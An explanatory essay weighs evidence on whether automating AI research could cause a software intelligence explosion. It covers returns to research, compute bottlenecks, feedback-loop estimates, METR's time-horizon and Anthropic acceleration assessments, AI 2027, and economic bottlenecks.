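With a fixed number of human researchers, the feedback exponent p was 1 − b, where b is the loss from ideas getting harder to find, so any b above zero ruled out a runaway. When AI does the research, even with a fixed number of computers, p is 1 + a − b, where a is the gain from added labour. Growth runs away if a is greater than b and slows down if a is smaller.

Economists often combine the two exponents into the returns to research, r, which is the number of times a technology doubles when the cumulative research effort behind it doubles once. If effort grows at a steady rate, r equals a/b, so a runaway requires r above 1. The table shows what happens if a is 1, computing power stays fixed and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months.

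| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.7 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12 years |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 511 years |

These figures leave out the generation time, as if the feedback were immediate. If a is 1, the estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply an r of about 5 for chips, 0.45 for American agriculture and 0.3 for the whole US economy. AI software would therefore run away if its returns to research were like those for chips, but not if they were like those for agriculture.

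Software can still improve a great deal when r is below 1. Suppose automation at first makes research ten times as fast, because a company can run far more AI researchers than it could hire people. Growth would then slow with every doubling. By the time it fell back to its rate before automation, software would have improved 10,000-fold if r is 0.8, but only tenfold if r is 0.5.

### Estimates from the record of AI software

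In Forethought's report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine whether r is above 1 for AI software. They use the term "software intelligence explosion" to mean progress that accelerates through better software, without new hardware. They compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown.

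Eth and Davidson had two main estimates of software progress for language models. One found that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as better fine-tuning. The other found that the cost of running a model of given ability halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, but part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson chose a value between these, six months, as the doubling time of efficiency. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put r above 1.

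In a companion paper, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a median of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the low end, growth would soon fade, and at the high end, ten doublings would take less than a year and a half.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the measurements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. If research effort grew at that pace and efficiency doubled every six months, r was between 1.3 and 2. But the eight-month estimate of the doubling time has a 95% range of 5 to 14 months, and a doubling time of 14 months would put r between 0.5 and 0.9.

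Two other problems bias estimates of r in opposite directions. The companies' computing power grew very quickly over the same years, so crediting researchers with all the progress makes r look too high. Measuring progress by efficiency makes r look too low, because efficiency only captures how much less computing power software needs to do what earlier software already did. It leaves out new abilities, such as those that turned a text predictor into ChatGPT, and Forethought thinks these may have mattered more than efficiency.

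Progress in today's language models also doesn't guarantee progress in whatever comes after them. Forethought cites a study of how efficiently algorithms of all kinds handle very large problems. About a quarter of the algorithm families doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average, but nearly half hardly improved over several decades.

### A hundred times as many researchers

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so extra researchers add less if they have to wait for computers. A software intelligence explosion would have to happen with a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power in AI research.

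The quantity they wanted is the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is high, clever researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power by choosing and designing their experiments better. When it is low, ideas pile up untested. As an illustration, suppose that labour and computing power start out equally important, and that the number of researchers then rises a hundredfold while computing power stays the same:

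| σ | Rise in effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | not quite 2-fold |
| 0 | none |

If σ is above 1, a runaway requires a to be greater than b, as before. If σ is exactly 1, it requires labour's share of a to be greater than b. If σ is below 1, the fixed computing power caps research effort however many AI researchers there are. A runaway would then require b to be negative, meaning that discoveries make further discoveries so much easier that human researchers alone could have set it off. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

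Whitfill and Wu gathered figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. Computing power became much cheaper over that period while wages rose. If companies respond by buying much more computing power per employee, that suggests the two can replace each other. On this basis they estimated σ at 2.58.

Another version of the estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's best model, since a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. It therefore counts how many such experiments a company can afford. The best models grew so fast that the price of one near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. Companies still shifted their spending towards computing, as buyers do when something gets more expensive and they can't manage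 without it. This version put σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

So the same companies' spending supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether one counts calculations or experiments, and the data don't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption forces the number of near-full-size experiments to stay constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The one-third figure is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024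 and final training runs took 10%.

Forethought argues that better algorithms ease the computing bottleneck because each experiment needs less computing, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, this doesn't help because the same algorithms also make the company's best model more advanced, and experiments have to grow to match it. Getting steadily better at predicting how a large model will behave from tests on small ones would help. If AI systems doing research could do that, the limit that computing sets on progress would rise as they improved.

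### Fifteen percent for every point

Cunningham and his eight co-authors avoid the question of how AI, people and computers combine. They measure the strength of the whole loop, in which better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better software. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another, and the strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

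1. The returns to research. They take algorithmic efficiency to be tripling every year. Staff and the computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.
2. The capability gained from better software. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They assume that doubling efficiency does as much for a model as doubling the computing power used to train it, which adds about 4.5 points. As an elasticity this is about 6.5.
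3. The research effort gained from more capable AI. Hardly any direct evidence exists for this one.

The loop sustains itself if its strength is above 1. The known factors multiply to 6.5 (1 × 6.5), so each extra point on the index has to add more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

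To see whether it does, they looked at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies at that time had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56. A strength of 1 would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

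In terms of the formula p = 1 + ac − b, 0.56 means that each 1% improvement in software adds only about 0.56% to research effort, compared with 1% under full automation in the simple model. If researchers double the efficiency of AI software, the index rises by 4.5 points and, at 9% a point, research effort rises by 48%. With an r of 1, effort would have to double for the next doubling in efficiency to arrive as quickly as the last. The next doubling therefore takes about 35% longer, assuming that researchers never duplicate each other's work and that the company doesn't also hire people or buy chips.

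The value of r is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues took the tripling of efficiency from a 2024 study that covered only the main training run. They also list a 2026 estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all parts of model development are included. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, r would be 2.1 and the loop's strength about 1.2, enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

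But research effort may have grown faster as well. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. If spending on AI coders averaged even a tenth of the research budget, total research effort would have grown nearly twice as fast as assumed. The value of r would then be about 0.6, unless software progress sped up to match.

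A strength above 1 would not guarantee a long acceleration either. Suppose training a model has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. AI can then cut the total by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting short acceleration a growth spurt. They describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but almost none after spending a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at a labour cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

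In a note on the paper, two co-authors from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list many reasons why an acceleration might not last, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### Half strength or a tenth

Less than two weeks after the paper came out, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2, well below Cunningham and colleagues' 0.56. Naam uses their model, so the difference must come from its inputs.

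The fourfold gain in productivity is the most debatable number. The paper says it is very likely an overestimate, because engineers were judging their own work. It also says that research output rises by less than researchers' productivity, because labour is only one input. It cites an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making people four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold.

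A second route leads to the same number. Naam's follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), reports that OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per researcher, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Here is the strength of the loop for different gains over the 16 points, with the other two elasticities unchanged:

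| Gain in research productivity | Where the figure comes from | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | code merged per engineer at Anthropic | 0.84 |
| 4-fold | Anthropic staff survey | 0.56 |
| 2-fold | top of METR's survey of technical workers | 0.28 |
| 1.6-fold | experiments per researcher at OpenAI | 0.19 |
| 1.4-fold | bottom of METR's survey | 0.14 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because they cover different periods and companies, but they show that the two sides mainly disagree about what AI has done for research so far. An engineer who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for a training run, so Naam's range is probably closer to the truth for the period as a whole. Counting experiments may understate the gain, though, because AI could also help researchers choose better ones.

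Both estimates average over the past, so they would understate the current rate if the effect is rising. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9% a point, but the latest rate would be 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is rising, and METR's later finding that AI had sped up progress inside Anthropic fits that. No company has published the series of measurements that would show how steeply it rises.

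Naam gives two more reasons to expect a weak loop. He argues that running many AI agents in parallel solves more problems sooner, but that the benefit for harder problems shrinks very quickly as the number of agents grows. He also doubts that test scores translate into research ability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that AI systems complete 80% of the time. The lengths that forecasters derive from the capabilities index are 33 times those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times those Google found. If he is right, a gain on the index may add less to research than it seems to.

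Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI, points to software engineering as a precedent. Many companies now let AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and have sped up only moderately. He expects people to hand over anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, and to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to define. If he is right, people will remain a bottleneck even when AI can do every task they can specify.

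Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of progress. AI can learn to do a larger share of research tasks, or it can do its existing share with less computing power. In his model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, and faster progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other. If AI can do only 90% of the tasks, people still have to do the remaining 10%, however little computing power the AI needs.

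Tadepalli calibrates the model to recent data and finds that AI is probably taking over tasks fast enough, while efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold. An acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations, but that figure depends on the ranges he chose for his inputs, so it isn't quite the chance of one happening. Uncertainty about the pace of efficiency gains explains 45% of the uncertainty in his result. This quantity also moves Cunningham and colleagues' loop from 0.56 to 1.2.

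The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a conclusion closer to Naam's. According to Smith's (2026) summary of their work in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has cost more than the last, and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. By itself, this implies only that b is above zero, and a runaway is still possible if a is larger than b.

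All these estimates leave out AI's effect on hardware. More capable AI earns more money to buy chips, and it can also help design and manufacture them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that even if the software feedback loop stalls, loops in chip technology and production could still accelerate progress, though they would start more gradually.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad challenged the idea in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), before most of these measurements existed. He takes the hypothesis to be that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and he argues that it rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders haven't supported. He thinks that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that in research good ideas usually get harder to find and some slow step usually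 holds up the rest.

Thorstad's main targets are the two best-known philosophical defences, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom. Chalmers's 2010 argument assumes that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10% more intelligent can always build a successor that is another 10% more intelligent, the series never stops. Thorstad replies that this assumption is the point in dispute. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they total little more than 20%.

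Chalmers had considered diminishing returns, and answered that small differences in ability can have large effects. Alan Turing's brain was not so different from an average one, but he helped to invent the computer. The example shows that ability matters a great deal at one moment in one field, but not that the next equal step in ability would yield as much.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as effort divided by the difficulty of making progress. He suggests that the difficulty might be low just when machines reach the human level, for example if a single missing insight had been holding them back. Thorstad objects that this could explain a sudden burst of improvement, but not growth that continues through several orders of magnitude.

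Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* gave an earlier answer to the worry about diminishing returns, drawing on biology. It framed the issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more intelligence comes from using intelligence to search for it. It argued that improving brains did not get sharply harder during human evolution, because the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step before it. This is some evidence that better minds aren't exponentially harder to find, at least up to the human level. But natural selection changed brains by its own slow method throughout, so the case is weak evidence about engineers who use up the easy ideas first.

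Thorstad was right that his opponents had assumed the growth they needed to prove. Work from 2025 and 2026 partly answers him, since people can now estimate the assumption as a number, r, and that number isn't absurd. The record of chips suggests that an r above 1 wouldn't be unusual for a technology, though it would be for an economy. But none of the estimates shows that r would stay above 1 through several orders of magnitude, which the hypothesis as he defines it requires. His argument doesn't rule out the weaker claim that, with an r of 0.8 and a large enough initial boost, software could improve thousands of times over without a runaway.

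### What do the proofs of 2026 show?

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns which optimisation problems computers can solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

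These results count against one version of the diminishing-returns argument, which says that the remaining ideas on a long-studied problem are out of reach. Generations of specialists had worked on the Riemann hypothesis, and AI still found ideas that they had not. The new construction also shows that, at least in mathematics, AI can do more than recombine what people have already written.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He argues that AI has overtaken people wherever it can practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Patel argues that the results of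 AI research can be checked too, and that much of the work consists of persistently trying ideas from neighbouring fields.

If Patel is right, AI would take over a much larger share of research tasks, which is one of the two things Tadepalli's model requires. But one can't measure r from the proofs without knowing how much effort each result took, including failed attempts, and how much more the next result of similar importance takes. One would also expect a run of famous proofs when a new kind of researcher enters an old field and takes the best discoveries first, as in Chollet's simulation. Mathematicians had built up a stock of problems that suited machines, and nobody yet knows how quickly the machines will exhaust it.

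A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not make the AI that found it any better at finding proofs. AI can speed up its own improvement only if its discoveries are about AI itself, and that research depends on experiments that need a lot of computing power, which mathematicians can mostly do without. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation. To find out whether a new training method works on the largest models, a company may have to train one, which can take months and a large part of its chips.

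## Is AI progress speeding up?

By most measures that researchers use, AI has improved faster since 2024 than it did before, and at Anthropic the pace of the past year was probably about twice the earlier one. But the tests behind these figures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where progress may have sped up more than in other areas, and nobody has yet shown that the pace is still rising.

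### Tasks measured in human hours

METR rates an AI system by its time horizon, the length of task that the system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it arrives at the number:

1. Skilled people attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for people.
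3. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. An agent's success rate on a particular two-hour task can also be well above or below 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

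In METR's first set of data, which began in 2019 and ran to early 2025, the best time horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the more recent doubling time at about four months, which is eightfold a year. The newsletter Understanding AI lists the time horizons of several leading models, and the doubling times in the last column follow from them:

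| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

The last few rows are uncertain. METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks in January, but it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Even with the larger set, the upper bound for one leading model was 2.3 times the central estimate.

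The strongest systems have since become too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. To find where an agent's success rate falls to half, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, but only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. When METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% range of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR now calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

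The answer also depends on the kind of task. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer. Agents do worse on messier work, and the people whose times METR uses start each task without prior context, as a new hire would. But for large software tasks whose results are easy to check, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively put the horizon in March 2026 at between a month and several years. Because the horizon varies so much by task, no single number describes the length of task AI can do, although the trend on a fixed set of tasks is still meaningful.

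### A straight line that changes slope

The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on many tests rather than one set of tasks. It uses models' scores on the tests they share to estimate how difficult each test is and how able each model is. A new model can therefore get a score on the same scale as its predecessors even after the older tests have become too easy. Epoch AI defined the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

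Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in the index and three other measures, including METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale. It fitted eight curves to the early data and checked how well each predicted the next six months. On three of the four measures, assuming steady progress gave poor predictions. The best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the ordinary ones.

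One of the eight curves was a hyperbola. It didn't fit best overall, but several curves that bend upwards fitted nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate. (METR had found in 2025 that an exponential fitted its time horizons much better than a hyperbola did, but its data ended just as reasoning models were arriving.) Nagy and colleagues had the same problem with the history of computing, where one curve that keeps bending and two exponentials joined together fitted about equally well.

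The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets only five tries and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers haven't trained their models for that situation. Developers have trained models heavily on code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and the three measures that showed acceleration consist largely of such problems.

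The index doesn't obviously show a second acceleration after that. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in autumn 2026 with a score of 166. The gain was therefore 20 points in roughly the year before GPT-5 and 16 points in a little over a year after it. Three scores are thin evidence, and they aren't exact. For example, Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026) give it 166 in *The Epoch Brief*.

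### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public scores leave out the models that companies keep for their own use, and those models would speed up research first. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first outside study to include them in detail. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's method. METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

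METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or by 3 times. These are the main figures:

| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Pace since October 2025 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index | 1.9 times the earlier pace |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
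| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same estimate with every developer's models included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | perhaps 80% |

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the doubling is not real, or its models may be less finely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

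METR says the 80% is a guess. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers told it of "signs of life".

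Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative because that evidence could help competitors. This included METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its details about bottlenecks, which would most help an outsider judge whether the acceleration will last. METR had this evidence when it reached its verdict, which is a reason to give the verdict more weight than the index alone would justify, though the public has to take it on trust.

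A LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the scores also fit well with a one-off jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR rejects a jump alone as the explanation, but if there was both a jump and a smaller change of slope, part of the year's gain won't recur. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached double, which would mean it was still rising in the autumn.

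An early sign of this result came in August, when Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had crossed it in July. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

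### Eight times the code

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who took no part in the assessment, roughly estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. Models improve because companies train them on more computing power and because better software gets more out of that power. If each used to supply half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If software used to supply two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

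Experiments take computing power as well as labour. If the two matter equally, four times the labour only doubles the research effort, and nine times the labour triples it. Cotra therefore estimates that the acceleration required four to nine times as much labour at the start, and perhaps requires ten times as much now, because faster research has used up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain from the newest internal models, close to her figure, but such reports have a poor record. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey in May, it found that the results were weak evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. A better-documented survey of 130 research staff in March 2026 put the gain at about fourfold, though Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

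Anthropic's code counts are firmer but harder to interpret. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

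A discussion under a LessWrong post by Kwa, another METR researcher, helps to explain why. Suppose an engineer spends half her time writing code and half on other work, such as choosing what to build and checking whether it worked, and each project needs both in a fixed proportion. Even if AI made the coding instant, she could only take on twice as many projects and so produce twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means that the proportion has changed, and people now write code they would once have thought not worth writing.

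Anthropic describes an example of this kind of work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have spent four years on them, so they don't count as four years of progress. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI similarly expects overall progress to lag behind its rising counts of code and experiments.

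AI's help is also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. At Anthropic, Claude has become very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Mythos Preview made code that trains a small model run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. Choosing the goal is still mostly up to people. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 129 working sessions, picked because the researcher had chosen a poor next step. It suggested a better one 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Picking sessions this way makes the comparison with people unfair, but the improvement between models is still informative.

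If METR is right about the doubling, very low estimates of AI's effect on research become harder to defend. Naam based his case for a weak feedback loop on experiments per researcher at OpenAI, which rose only 1.6-fold, but by Cotra's reasoning, doubling the pace takes two to three times the research effort. Naam could answer that the two companies differ, or that the scores have risen faster than real research ability.

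### AI 2027 as an extrapolation

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research in the course of 2027. One version of the forecast behind it assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes T, the total is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T/(1 − 0.9) = 10T

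so infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. In the feedback equation, this corresponds to a p of about 1.15. Here is the rule applied to a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, with a first doubling of four months:

| Doublings | Time horizon | Months if every doubling takes four | Months if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 10 working weeks | 20 | 16 |
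| 10 | 6 working years | 40 | 26 |
| 20 | 6,000 working years | 80 | 35 |
| 30 | 6 million working years | 120 | 38 |
| infinitely many | infinite | never | 40 |

Under the 10% rule, the horizon becomes infinite in June 2029. If the first doubling took seven months, this would take 70 months instead of 40. The infinity is an effect of the scale, as Ord pointed out, and a system that reached it could still fail at half of all tasks. More importantly, the paths with shrinking and constant doubling times are less than four months apart after five doublings, which is well within the error of METR's measurements. The fall in the doubling time from seven months to four is about what the 10% rule would produce in five doublings, but a single drop when reasoning models arrived would look the same.

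The forecast did reasonably well in its first year and a half. In the scenario, AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. Cotra's conversion of METR's result puts Anthropic's speedup at two to three times in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that events are now several months ahead of the scenario. But sorenj, in *sorenj's Shortform*, recalls that the second half of 2025 felt slower than the scenario, and that Kokotajlo pushed his expected dates back near the end of that year, although time horizons were close to the predicted path.

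This is a good record, but it covers only the part that was easy to predict. In the scenario, algorithmic progress is 50 times as fast by September 2027, and a speed-up of two or three times is only weak evidence for that. In December 2025, the forecasters added a warning to AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

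Other specialists have recently made forecasts that were too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes making forecasts in early 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The old trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Within a month or so the forecasts seemed much too conservative, and by May METR had measured a model at 16 hours or more. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

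But forecasters haven't always been too cautious. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a later model from the team behind AI 2027, cites Moravec's 1988 prediction that AI would match human abilities in general by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The recent misses are a reason to distrust forecasts that extend the old trend, but they don't show which faster curve should replace it.

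### What a doubled pace shows

A doubled pace is a higher growth rate, but step 3 of the accelerating-change argument requires a growth rate that keeps rising. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace. If the pace stays at this level, next year will bring another two years' worth, and growth will be exponential again with a shorter doubling time. If the pace instead doubles with every further two years' worth of progress, the next two years' worth will take six months, the two after that will take three months, and infinitely many such steps will fit within a year. METR's comparison of one period with another is consistent with both scenarios.

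The growth of a total can also accelerate when the growth of its parts does not. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger share of the total. Even if neither company sped up, the combined rate would climb towards tenfold and stop there. Something similar could happen in research if a fast-improving part, such as training on problems with checkable answers, comes to make up most of the total.

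Anthropic's staff and computing power for training also kept growing during the acceleration, though computing power grew no faster than before. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one called it the biggest factor. Companies are also spending far more on running AI agents. Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for a single OpenAI researcher. Self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without such increases, and METR's figures can't show whether it would.

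Cotra points out that maintaining the doubled pace requires more help from AI each year, unless computing power also grows faster. This is because the easy ideas run out sooner at that pace, while the human workforce grows at roughly its old rate. If AI's help stopped growing, the pace would fall back towards the old one.

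## How far would bottlenecks and physical limits hold a runaway back?

If some essential work still needs people, bottlenecks could keep the whole economy growing at close to its usual rate, however fast AI improves. Physical limits rule out infinite growth but leave room for computer speed to double more than a hundred times. Energy use on Earth can grow far less before it reaches a physical limit, and an economy that grew explosively by using more energy could reach that limit within decades.

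### Half the work for nothing

Step 5 of the accelerating-change argument is that fast progress in one field carries over to the rest of life. This step is weakest when tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. A builder with twice as many bricks and the same amount of mortar can't build twice as many walls.

Suppose an economy has fifty office workers and fifty physical workers, and every unit of output needs both kinds of work in the same proportion. If software does all the office work for free, the fifty office workers can move to physical work. Output doubles, but it can't rise further until physical work becomes more productive.

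The gains shrink long before office work is free:

| Productivity of office work | Total output | Share of workers in offices | Gain in output if office productivity doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% | 20% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 5% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 0.5% |
| unlimited | 2 | 0% | none |

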